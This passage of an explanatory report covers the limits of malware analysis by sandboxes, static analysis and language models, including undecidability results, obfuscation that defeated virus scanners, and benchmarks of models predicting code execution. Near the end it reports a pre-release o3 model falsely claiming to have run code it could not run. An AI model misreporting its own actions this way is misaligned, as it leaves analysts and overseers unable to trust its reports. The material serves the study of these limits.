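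For the toy program, the system would label the year and save a snapshot where the program compares it with 2030. It would later restore the snapshot, change the year to 2030 and record ALARM, along with the condition that led to it. It would also have to change every copy of the year and every number calculated from it. Otherwise the program might reach a state that no real run could produce, and crash or do something meaningless.

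Moser and colleagues tested the system on 308 samples from an antivirus company, which covered 18 of the 20 most common types of malware in July 2006. Of these samples, 172 used labelled data to choose a branch. In 151 of them, about half of all the samples, exploring the other branches increased the amount of code that ran by more than 10%. In 43, the amount more than tripled. Some of the added code was unimportant, such as a routine that quits when another copy of the malware is already running. But the system also found Blaster's attack and the dates it would happen.

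The main drawback is that the number of paths can double with every choice in the program. Moser and colleagues allowed 20 seconds per path and 100 seconds per sample, and 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths when the time ran out. A malware author could make this worse by adding choices, or could base a choice on a calculation that the system cannot reverse. Avllazagaj and colleagues consider the method too slow for large numbers of samples.

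The network is a harder problem. If the system restored a snapshot while the program was communicating with a real server, the program would resend its messages and the server would probably disconnect. Moser and colleagues therefore blocked all network traffic and gave the program random characters whenever it tried to read a reply. This works for a bot that compares each message with a fixed list of commands, because the system can work out from the comparisons which messages would trigger an action. The toy program has no such list, so random characters would be no more useful than placeholder text from a fake server.

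## What the text of a program can and cannot settle

Reading code avoids the main weakness of a sandbox run, because an analyst who reads the toy program will see its test for the year 2030 whatever the current date is. But reading has limits too. Some are mathematical and apply to both human experts and software, while others arise because the code that matters is missing from the file.

### Questions that no program can always answer

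In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Deciding this is called the *halting problem*.

The usual proof starts by supposing that someone has written a perfect halting checker. A programmer could then write a new program that runs the checker on its own code, loops for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop for ever. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

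In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. By *Rice's theorem*, any property of a program's behaviour is undecidable if some programs have it and others don't. For example, no method can always tell whether a program will ever print the word ALARM, even though checking whether its text contains the word is easy.

No checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will print ALARM. Any program can be changed so that it prints nothing until it finishes, then prints ALARM. The changed program prints ALARM exactly when the original would stop, so a perfect checker could also tell whether any program stops, which is the halting problem and is impossible to solve.

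These proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a tool could follow a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would mean it was looping. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so this rarely helps.

### The program that contradicts its detector

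Cohen applied the same reasoning to malware in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), later published in a journal as *Computer Viruses* (1987). The security blog 3OHA calls this work the first formal account of the subject in *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024). Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered.

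His argument supposes that someone has a perfect virus detector, which requires three things:

1. The detector labels every program as either a virus or not a virus.
2. It always finishes.
3. It is always right.

The detector is itself a program, so another program can contain a copy of it and run that copy on its own code. Here is Cohen's example with printing ALARM in place of infecting other programs:

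```
answer = run the detector on this program
if answer is "harmless":
    print "ALARM"
```

If the detector returns "harmless", the program prints ALARM, so the detector is wrong. If it returns "harmful", the program prints nothing, so it is wrong again. Therefore, no detector can meet all three requirements. Real tools fail different requirements. Some return "unknown" in difficult cases, some would run forever if they had no time limit, and many make mistakes.

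Cohen used a similar contradiction to show that no method can always tell whether two versions of a virus do the same thing. An analyst therefore has no perfect test for whether a new sample is old malware in disguise.

Cohen also considered detecting viruses by their behaviour, but viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. Under his definition, even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus, because it produces a modified copy of itself in another program. The compiler does this only on certain inputs, so a tool to predict it would have to judge those inputs by their text, which is the original problem again.

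### What the theorems leave possible

The theorems rule out a method that is correct on every program, but they do not make any particular program impossible to analyse. Anyone can work out when the toy program's ALARM line will run by doing the arithmetic.

Cohen concluded that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected," but also that an attacker can get around any detector. One of his example viruses marked infected files with the number 1234567 in the first line. A defender could catch it by refusing to run files that began that way, and an attacker could get past this defence by changing the number.

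This only appears to conflict with the second result that 3OHA describes, the existence of undetectable viruses. Cohen had a particular, fixed virus in mind, whereas the later result is about viruses that change as they spread. For any detector, one of the virus's possible descendants contains a copy of that detector and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. No error-free detector can therefore catch every descendant, though a defender can still catch any given one.

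Running and reading also fail in different ways. A run can show that a program does something, but not that it never will. *CWM* (2025), which introduces a language model trained on execution traces, applies this to halting. Watching a program for a limited time cannot establish that it runs for ever, and collecting traces for every possible input is not feasible.

With unlimited time, an analyst could run a program on one input for one second, then on two inputs for two seconds each, then on three for three seconds each, and so on. If some input makes the program print ALARM, this search will eventually find it. If none does, the search will never end, and the analyst will never know from it whether a later run would print ALARM.

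Static analysis can sometimes prove that a behaviour never occurs. Without its last two lines, for example, the toy program would have no instruction that can open a connection. A sound analyser could then prove, as no number of sandbox runs could, that the program never contacts a server on any date or machine.

A cautious analyser sometimes raises false alarms. If the toy program tested for a remainder of 2 instead of 1, it would never print ALARM, because the remainder is always 1. But a cautious analyser that did not work out the loop would still warn that it might. Designers can reduce false alarms by making their analysers more precise, but they cannot eliminate them, because a sound analyser that always finished and never raised a false alarm would be a perfect detector.

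Cohen thought that defenders might have to accept flagging many harmless programs and missing some viruses in order to catch most of them. He suggested reporting events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold. But he pointed out that an attacker who knew the threshold could write a virus that stayed below it.

### Values that are expensive to work out

Even when a program's text fully determines its behavior, working out that behavior may take too long. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) studied obfuscation that replaces a number with a calculation. They call the hidden numbers *opaque constants*, and their examples are much harder to work out than the toy program's total.

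In the strongest version, an analyser can be sure of the number only if it knows whether a long logical formula has a solution. Each variable in the formula can be true or false, and a solution is a combination of values that makes the whole formula true. Finding out whether one exists is a version of the 3-satisfiability problem. With 200 variables there are 2^200 combinations, or about 10^60. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time as the formulas grow, although some individual formulas are easy to solve.

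Programs use numbers to specify which instruction to run next and where to find their data. If an analyser cannot determine these numbers, it may be unable to tell which functions the program calls. Moser and colleagues built a tool that hides these numbers and tested it on three worms that four commercial virus scanners had all recognised. Afterwards, two of the scanners missed all three worms, and the other two missed one each. A more advanced research tool, which looked for code that copies the program to another location, had also recognised all three worms but now recognised none.

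Programs usually still worked after the numbers in them were hidden. The researchers applied their tool to 93 standard Linux utilities, which then passed all 210 checks in their test suite. With the simpler version of the technique, the code more than tripled in size on average, and programs that do a lot of calculation took about 50% longer to run. A malware author may not mind the slowdown, because the malware runs on someone else's computer.

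Three worms is a small sample, and the scanners are nearly twenty years old. The researchers said nobody had yet found these techniques in real malware. They considered treating any heavily disguised program as suspicious, but this would also flag some legitimate software, so they recommended running the code instead.

### Code that is locked or somewhere else

A program can also contain encrypted code without containing the key. When it runs, it derives a key from something on the machine, such as the name of a company's network, and tries to decrypt the code. This produces a working program on the intended victim's computer and nonsense anywhere else. Packed malware is easier to deal with because the file contains everything needed to restore the original code.

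A person or model reading the file can tell that it decrypts and runs hidden code, but not what that code does. Understanding the visible code better will not help, because decryption depends on a name found on the victim's machine. Running the file in a sandbox will not reveal what the hidden code does either, unless the operator happens to reproduce that name.

Whether an analyst can guess the key depends on where it comes from. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, so trying them all at a million guesses a second would take more than 10^25 years. But if the analyst knows the key comes from a network name and has a list of ten million likely names, checking the whole list at the same rate takes ten seconds.

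The last two lines of the toy program are even harder to analyze, because they download text from the author's server and run it. Locked code is at least in the file in encrypted form, but these instructions are not in the file, and the author may not have written them yet. However intelligent a reader is, they cannot work out from the program today what the server will send next month. A language model that describes the downloaded program in detail is guessing, perhaps from similar malware it saw in training.

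A sound analyser would have to report that the toy program might do anything its user is allowed to do on the machine. That report is correct and useful, because the analyst learns from it that whoever controls the server can control the program. An analyst might reasonably refuse to run the program for that reason alone, but the report does not establish that the server's owner intends any harm.

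When a program's behavior depends on what a server sends it, a sandbox with internet access has an advantage over a language model reading the code, because the sandbox can record what the server sends during the run. If the code is encrypted, neither method has an advantage until someone finds the key.

### How many steps a language model can take

All of these limits apply to language models, along with some that come from their design. Most current models are *transformers*, which produce each token by passing everything in the context window through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, using the results of the layer below. A longer input therefore adds parallel computation but hardly increases the number of steps the model can run in sequence.

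Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper limits on this number for Google's Gemma 3 models. For the largest, which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the limit is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where *T* is the number of tokens in the sequence. Doubling the length of the sequence adds only 20 steps. At the model's maximum length, the total is 11,662. Each step is a basic operation, such as adding two numbers inside the model, so following a single line of code may take many of them.

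Some long calculations can be done in few sequential steps. The toy program's loop performs a thousand additions one after another, but a machine that works in parallel could add the numbers in pairs, repeat with the results, and finish in ten rounds. Other calculations do not seem to have such a shortcut. For example, if someone rotates an object many times in different directions, the order matters, and it is hard to find the final position without following the rotations in sequence.

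Written reasoning gets around the limit on a single pass. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can continue from where the last one stopped. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let *n* be the length of the input and *t* the number of reasoning tokens, which may depend on *n*. They write CoT(t) for the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t* reasoning tokens, and prove that

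TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", and TIME(*t*) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t* steps. The right-hand side omits some slowly growing factors.

To prove the left-hand part, Merrill and Sabharwal design a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, writing one token per step to record what the machine wrote and where it moved. The transformer attends to these tokens to reconstruct the current contents of the machine's memory. The right-hand part holds because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer. Each of the n + t passes attends to at most n + t tokens, so the work grows at most with the square of n + t.

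Their results for different amounts of reasoning include some problems about *finite-state machines*, which are devices that read symbols one at a time and store only which of a fixed number of states they are in. A turnstile that is either locked or unlocked is an example.

| Reasoning tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that need a fixed number of parallel rounds; they cannot imitate every finite-state machine |
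| In proportion to log n | Perhaps slightly more; they still cannot always tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| In proportion to n | They can imitate any finite-state machine |
| In proportion to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in the class P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of n |

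The results on what transformers cannot do with little or no reasoning rely on conjectures in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved, and they assume that the numbers inside the model have limited precision. The results on what transformers can do apply to an idealised transformer with a slightly modified design. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) still presents the result for the class P as the standard account of what a polynomial number of reasoning steps adds.

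Reasoning can take a huge number of tokens. A modern processor can carry out a billion simple steps in about a second. A model that copied Merrill and Sabharwal's method would need about a billion tokens to follow them, a thousand times as many as fit in a context window of one million. It could avoid most of this work by finding a shortcut, such as the pairing trick for the toy program's loop, but a malware author can choose a calculation with no known shortcut. More reasoning never makes an undecidable question decidable, because a transformer is a program and Turing's proof applies to it.

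The limit on a single pass also depends on the model's design. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that the number of steps between readable outputs has grown slowly in recent open models. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that this number for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that pass unreadable internal states from one step to the next could increase the number sharply. DiffusionGemma, which revises a draft repeatedly before giving its final text, may be one such design. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives its upper limit as 608,016 steps if the information passed between revisions is unreadable, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model.

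### Why the theory does not predict accuracy

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the limit on what a model can compute in a single pass. They used a puzzle equivalent to tracking an object through a series of rotations and naming its final position out of 60 possibilities. They trained small transformers to answer without written reasoning, showing them the correct position after every rotation during training. Transformers with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Transformers that wrote down each position solved every length tested, up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced this written reasoning with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

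This agrees closely with the theory, but the same study shows why the theory is a poor guide to a model's performance on ordinary code. The researchers described the rotation puzzle in words to Qwen3-32B, an open model. With full written reasoning, it was right 62% of the time for four rotations and only 29% for eight. A transformer that kept a correct written record would get all of these right. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such a transformer exists, but not that training will produce it. He and colleagues also tested small transformers on a related puzzle that a single pass can solve in principle. Without reasoning, the transformers scored only 25% at the longest length, because they had not learned the right method.

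Models can also do much better than the theory might suggest. A problem counts as too hard for a single pass if every single-pass method fails on at least some inputs, but He and colleagues point out that one of those methods might still be right on nearly all inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal's results apply as inputs grow without limit, whereas an analyst has a file of a particular length. Finding out how accurate a model is on ordinary programs therefore requires testing it.

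### Does undecidability matter for real malware?

Nobody needs to write malware like Cohen's self-contradicting program, so these theorems may have limited relevance in practice. Evans (2017) partly agrees in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writing that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommending a search for solutions that work well in practice.

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition and asked whether each one would stop on every input. The competition gives at most two points for a correct answer and deducts 32 for wrongly claiming that a program always stops. The researchers took ten answers to each question and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. Scored this way, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025,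 would have come second and third among the competition's specialised tools, although they did not run under the same conditions.

The models were much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly identified a program that could run forever, it validly described the endless loop only 41% of the time. The other correct answers may still be useful, but an analyst would have to trust them without proof. Scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that do several things at once.

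However, nobody wrote the competition's programs to fool these models. A malware author can test a program against a detector and keep changing it until the detector gets it wrong. The author needs only a program that this detector cannot handle, not an undecidable one. By Cohen's theorem, any detector that always answers yes or no will be wrong about some program. The theorem does not establish how hard such a program is to find, but Moser and colleagues' results suggest that in 2007 it was not very hard.

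The theorems also help readers judge claims about security products. If a company claims that its tool detects all malware and never raises a false alarm, the claim is false unless the company has restricted which programs the tool covers.

Encrypted code and downloaded code would be a problem even if every question about a program's text were decidable. If an author keeps the harmful instructions on a server, even a perfect analyser cannot find them in the text.

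## How well language models predict what code will do

The toy program's loop doesn't depend on a server or a hidden key, so a language model that reads it has everything it needs to work out the total. Researchers measure how often models get such questions right by giving a model a program and an input, asking for the output, and comparing the answer with what the program prints when run.

### Predicting, writing and summarising

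A question about execution has one right answer, and a model that gives 499,501 for the toy program's total is wrong. A summary can be less exact and still be acceptable. "Adds up some numbers, checks the date and may print a warning" is a fair summary of most of the program, but an analyst could not tell from it whether the program will ever print ALARM. A coding task also has more than one right answer, because many different programs can do the same job.

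A model can understand a piece of code and still be wrong about what it will do. *CODEREASONER* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 questions about short functions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had answered wrongly. The model had misunderstood the code in only three of them. In the other 47, it understood the code but made a mistake while working through the run. One function swaps certain letters in a word for as long as the word contains an "a". The word "biec" has no "a", so the function returns it unchanged. The model explained the rule correctly, then claimed that "biec" contained an "a" and answered "boic".

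Tang and colleagues also point out that a model of this size came within a few percentage points of OpenAI's larger GPT-4o on one test of writing code, but the gap was up to 20 points on predicting outputs. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that a model that writes good code can also predict what someone else's code will do.

### A short history

In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Zaremba and Sutskever trained neural networks to read short synthetic programs and predict their output. Nye and colleagues showed in *Show Your Work* (2021) that models did better if they wrote intermediate results on a "scratchpad", an early form of chain-of-thought reasoning. CRUXEval, which became a standard test in 2024, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. A model must predict a function's output from its input, or find an input that produces a given output.

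*CWM* describes how Meta tried to teach a model directly to predict what code does. Meta recorded more than 120 million Python functions as they ran, noting the values of their variables after each line, and used the recordings to train its Code World Model. In a trial with a smaller model of 8 billion parameters, adding such recordings to the training data raised its accuracy at predicting outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. But it did not improve the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, which went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

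The full-size CWM scored 94.3% on CRUXEval when it reasoned in writing first. That leaves little room for improvement on functions this short, so researchers have moved on to longer runs and more complicated code.

### One program, four questions

The benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026 tests whether models can follow longer runs. Its worked example is the contest program mentioned at the start, which takes a string of zeros and ones. The program combines the characters in each stretch of the string from left to right using NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. It then counts the stretches whose result is 1.

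The program does this without looking at every stretch separately. It keeps count of how many stretches ending at the current character come out as 0 ("zeros") and how many come out as 1 ("ones").

- If the next character is 0, the new value of zeros is 1, and the new value of ones is the old zeros plus the old ones.
- If the next character is 1, the new value of zeros is the old ones, and the new value of ones is the old zeros plus 1.

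After each character, the program adds the new value of ones to its running total. For the input 00110, the calculation goes like this:

| Character | Zeros | Ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The long input repeats 01 until it has 1,002 characters. A reader can see the pattern after filling in a few rows of a table, without completing all 1,002. The value of `ones` is 2 at every 1, and at every 0 it is one less than the character's position in the string. The total is therefore 250,500 (0 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,000) plus 1,002 (501 twos), or 251,502.

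Chen and colleagues asked four questions about each program. They asked for the final output of a short run and of a long run of the same code. They also asked for the values of certain variables during the long run, first at a set point inside a loop and then just after the loop ended. In the example, after 501 characters, the total is 63,250 and `ones` is 500.

The benchmark has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly from programming contests. The researchers tested four models, three of them both with reasoning on and with it off (or, for GPT-5.6 Sol, set to its minimum). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, excluding the 49 of 11,200 requests that got no response.

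| Model and reasoning | Short run | Long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimum | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 | 55.3 |
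| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

Turning reasoning on raised the overall scores by 33 to 55 percentage points. A company that turns it off to save money when checking thousands of files would lose most of these models' accuracy.

With high reasoning, all four models did well on short runs and much worse on everything else. A test with only short runs would have rated GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro as almost equal, although they were 24 points apart on the values after the loop. The Python programs used identical code in the short and long runs, with only the input changed. Across 2,397 pairs of runs, switching to the longer input turned 528 right answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into right ones, compared with 339 and 26 for the high-reasoning settings alone.

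The hardest material came from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Chen and colleagues chose 30 inputs for one of its routines, which finds the cheapest way to move goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, and none of the 60 about intermediate values. The other six settings answered none correctly. The researchers point out that one routine cannot represent all library code, but the result shows how far accuracy can fall on ordinary, published software that wasn't written to be confusing.

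The scores are also imperfect estimates of what a model can do. The contest programs are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would make the scores too high. The researchers kept only one answer per question, so the results don't show how often a model would change its answer if asked again. The benchmark favours programs with clear loops and repeatable results, while malware's behaviour often depends on the date, the machine or the network.

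### Code from real projects

Contest programs mostly work with numbers and strings, while real applications pass around complicated objects and call functions in other files and libraries. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder this makes prediction. The researchers collected problems from CRUXEval and similar tests and from popular Python projects, then rated each on nine measures, such as how deeply the code nests its loops and how often it calls outside libraries. They selected 600 simpler and 600 more complex problems. None of the problems from CRUXEval and the similar tests was complex enough for the second group.

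On a sample of 500 problems, the models correctly predicted the output for an average of 72.3% of the simpler problems and 36.1% of the more complex ones. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 78.4% on the simpler problems and 44.4% on the complex ones. CWM, which scored 94.3% on CRUXEval, got 34.0% of the complex problems right. The prompts were different, so CWM's two scores are not strictly comparable, but a high CRUXEval score is a poor guide to performance on complex code.

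An analyst's questions may be even harder for a model than the ones Liu and colleagues asked. The researchers picked out the functions involved in each run, so the models did not have to search a whole project for them. They also showed each model the structure of the answer, so it only had to fill in the values.

Turning reasoning on or up helped by only about five percentage points in this study, much less than in Chen and colleagues' study. The prompts probably explain most of the difference. Liu and colleagues told every model to work through the program step by step and showed it a worked example, so even a model with reasoning turned off could write out its working. Chen and colleagues asked for the output in a fixed format with no room for working. If this explanation is right, models do better when they write down intermediate steps, and it makes little difference whether they do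 so in a separate reasoning mode or in the answer. That would also fit the theoretical limits on what a model can compute in a single pass.

A malware analyst often cares less about a program's exact output than about which functions it calls. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can work out from source code which functions call which others when a program runs. The benchmark contains 10,583 programs from more than 1,600 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and Java. Every call in its answer key occurred in a real run, which avoids arguments about whether the recorded calls are correct. But a call missing from the recorded run might still happen on some other input, so its absence doesn't prove that a model was wrong to predict it.

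### Finding the input that reaches a line

Analysts who find a suspicious line, such as the one that prints ALARM, often have to reason backwards to work out what would make the program reach it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, 2025) tested this on Python contest programs. They gave 14 models the full list of statements that a program had executed, including the result of every condition, and asked for an input that would make the program follow the same path. The average path had 233 statements and 103 branches.

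The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, found a correct input for 65.6% of the 509 paths. On paths with 10 to 50 conditions, the best reasoning models were right more than 60% of the time. Beyond 50 conditions, accuracy was mostly below 40% for every model. Without the labels in the list that gave loop counts and the results of conditions, no model reached 25%.

Wang and colleagues read the reasoning behind 50 of DeepSeek-R1's failures. The most common cause, in 13 cases, was misunderstanding what a library function does. Many of these functions handled queues and other data structures. The model could follow the program's own logic and still get the answer wrong because it had not been shown the library's code.

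A second experiment tested whether language models could tell if a path was possible at all, and if it would crash the program by dividing by zero. Reasoning often seemed to hurt accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 classified 36.2% of 2,010 paths correctly, although answering "crash" every time would have scored 71.9%. It recognised nearly all the impossible paths but also misclassified most of the crashing ones as impossible. In one case it found the division by zero and explained it correctly, then kept reasoning and changed its answer. It was right on 46.8% of paths when it wrote fewer than 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but only 26.5% when it wrote more. This pattern remained when the researchers compared paths of similar difficulty, so harder paths do not seem to explain it.

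Some of these errors may come from how the researchers defined the categories. They counted a path as crashing if it was possible up to the crash, even if the steps listed after the crash could never happen. A model that judged the whole list could reasonably call such a path impossible. Even so, this kind of mistake is dangerous in malware analysis. A model that made it about the toy program would report that the ALARM line can never run. The reasoning models in this experiment date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

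In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict which lines of each of 445 programs would run on a given input, and then to change the input so that the program would take a branch it had skipped. On the 47 hardest programs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the lines correctly 59.6% of the time and found a suitable input 91.5% of the time. It got both right for 55.3% of these programs.

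Multiplying the two separate scores gives 54.5%, almost the same as the combined score. So on these programs, a model's success at finding an input that reached the new branch was hardly any evidence that it could also predict which lines had run on the old input. Hasanov and colleagues saw a more extreme case in the smallest models, which found inputs for some programs but almost never predicted the lines correctly.

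Finding an input was probably easier because any input that reached the branch counted, whereas the list of lines had to match exactly. In Liu and colleagues' study, where the input had to produce a particular output, finding an input was harder than predicting the output. Another advantage of a proposed input is that an analyst can test it by running the program.

### Do small mistakes add up?

A simple calculation suggests that long runs should be very hard to predict. Suppose a model works through a program one step at a time, gets each step right with probability *p*, and never recovers from a mistake. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* steps right is

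p^n

A model that predicts each step with 99.9% accuracy has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of getting 1,000 steps in a row right. It would therefore get the final answer wrong nearly two times out of three.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, models did worse on longer runs, as the formula predicts, but the drop seems too small to fit it. Suppose every short run took 5 steps and every long run took 1,002, as in the NAND example. GPT-5.6 Sol's 93.0% on short runs would then mean 98.6% accuracy per step, which would give it about one correct long run in two million. It got 77.0% of them right. The formula could fit both scores only if the long runs were about 3.6 times as long as the short ones, but in the example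 they are about 200 times as long.

The assumptions behind the formula are also doubtful. A model that notices the pattern in the NAND example can skip nearly all the steps. One that reasons in writing can go back and correct a mistake. And mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misunderstands an instruction will probably get it wrong every time the loop reaches it.

Chen and colleagues also tested a related idea, that models fail when they have to keep track of too much data for too long. They measured each run's *cumulative state load*,

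L = |S₁| + |S₂| + … + |S_T|

where |S_t| is the amount of data the program holds at step *t*, and *T* is the number of steps. In the Python programs, errors generally became more common as L increased. However, this comparison mixed easy and hard questions and treated several answers about the same program as if they were unrelated.

The researchers then did a second analysis of 8,721 answers, controlling for question type, model, run length and the largest amount of data the program held at once. Doubling the state load multiplied the odds of an error by 0.859 (95% confidence interval 0.733 to 1.006). A number above 1 would mean more errors, so the study found no evidence that state load adds to the difficulty.

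In the same analysis, doubling the length of a run did raise the odds of an error by about 20%, and doubling the largest amount of data raised them by about 18%. But all three measures tend to rise together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. When the researchers left out state load, neither of the other two had a clear effect. They describe the analysis as exploratory and added it after other researchers had reviewed the paper.

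Longer inputs also change more than the number of steps. In the NAND example, the short run gives a one-digit answer, while the long run gives a six-digit answer and has much larger intermediate sums. In other programs, a longer input may lead to different branches. Any of these differences could cause extra mistakes. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need pairs of runs that repeat the same work a different number of times but are otherwise as similar as possible.

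Small mistakes probably do add up in some cases. When CWM wrote out full traces for CRUXEval functions, it got 96.9% of the intermediate states exactly right but only 88.0% of the final outputs. The formula is a reasonable warning about long calculations with no shortcut, but a poor way to estimate how often a model will be right about a particular program.

### When the shortcut is wrong

Shortcuts allow models to predict runs that would take far too long to follow, but they can also produce confident mistakes. Suppose the author of the toy program changes its loop to skip multiples of 3:

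```
total = 0
for each whole number i from 0 to 999:
    if i is not a multiple of 3:
        total = total + i
```

The multiples of 3 from 0 to 999 add up to 166,833. Subtracting that from 499,500 leaves 332,667, which has a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. The program prints ALARM only if the remainder is 1, so it can no longer print ALARM in any year.

A reader who sees a loop from 0 to 999 and recalls the familiar sum will still answer 499,500, get a remainder of 1 and give a false warning about the year 2030. If the author also changed the condition to test for a remainder of 6, the same mistake would be worse, because the reader would call the ALARM line unreachable when it would run from 2030 onwards.

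The models that Marinov and colleagues tested also relied on familiar code, and they made mistakes when the language's rules were altered. Some of the altered rules swapped the meanings of the plus and minus signs, while others replaced the usual operators with unfamiliar symbols. The models also did worse on longer and more complex programs. The human-written programs had a median length of 19 lines, compared with 786 for the computer-generated ones.

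Real programs rarely redefine the plus sign, but malware authors give functions misleading names and make small changes to well-known routines. A model that relies on its familiarity with similar code will tend to describe the well-known version instead of the altered one.

Even a model that has the right shortcut may give the wrong answer. In a small trial, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct rule for each of 12 difficult programs, similar to the pattern in the NAND example, and asked about each program three times. With one answer format, correct answers rose from 24 to 26 out of 36. With another, they stayed at 24. In some answers, the model stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic mistake, misread the input or miscopied a number. The trial is too small to show whether such hints help.

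### Claims of runs that never happened

In ordinary use, a model may present a prediction of what code will do as the result of a real run. The research organisation Transluce documented this in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025). The early version of OpenAI's o3 that it tested had no tool for running code but repeatedly claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer.

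This finding concerns an unreleased version of an old model, so it can't be used to estimate how often current models do the same. But it means an analyst cannot treat a model's claim that it ran the code as evidence that any code ran.

A detailed record is not much better evidence. When CWM predicted traces for CRUXEval functions, 99.6% of the traces had the correct format, but 12% of the final outputs were wrong. A predicted trace can list every line and variable in the right layout and still describe a run that could not have happened. The false report about "biec" also had numbered steps, which led to the wrong word.

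The reliable way to check whether a model ran the code is to use a record outside its answer. An agent's harness can log every command it runs and the output. If the log contains no run of the code, the model's stated result is a prediction, even if the model describes it as real output.

### Sandboxes that a model imagines

Some researchers deliberately use language models to simulate a run. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan et al., 2023) introduced ToolEmu, a system for finding dangerous behaviour in AI agents. Building a realistic copy of every tool an agent might use, such as an email account or a bank's payment system, takes a lot of work. ToolEmu instead gives a language model a description of the tool and has it generate a plausible response to each of the agent's actions. Another model then checks for actions that could have caused harm.

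Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged could really have happened. That is good enough for a first search, because a person can check each failure and discard the unrealistic ones. But the percentage does not show how many dangers ToolEmu missed.

Meta's researchers suggest developing CWM into a "neural debugger" that could predict what a program's variables will contain at some later line without running the lines in between, or trace code that nobody can run. They also trained CWM on three million records of agents working on software projects, including the computer's responses to the agents' commands, so its training included predicting what a real machine would return.

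An imagined sandbox is attractive for untrusted code because the sample never runs and so cannot damage the host. The model can also be given any date to assume, such as one in 2030. A good model might well predict correctly what the toy program's loop and date check will do.

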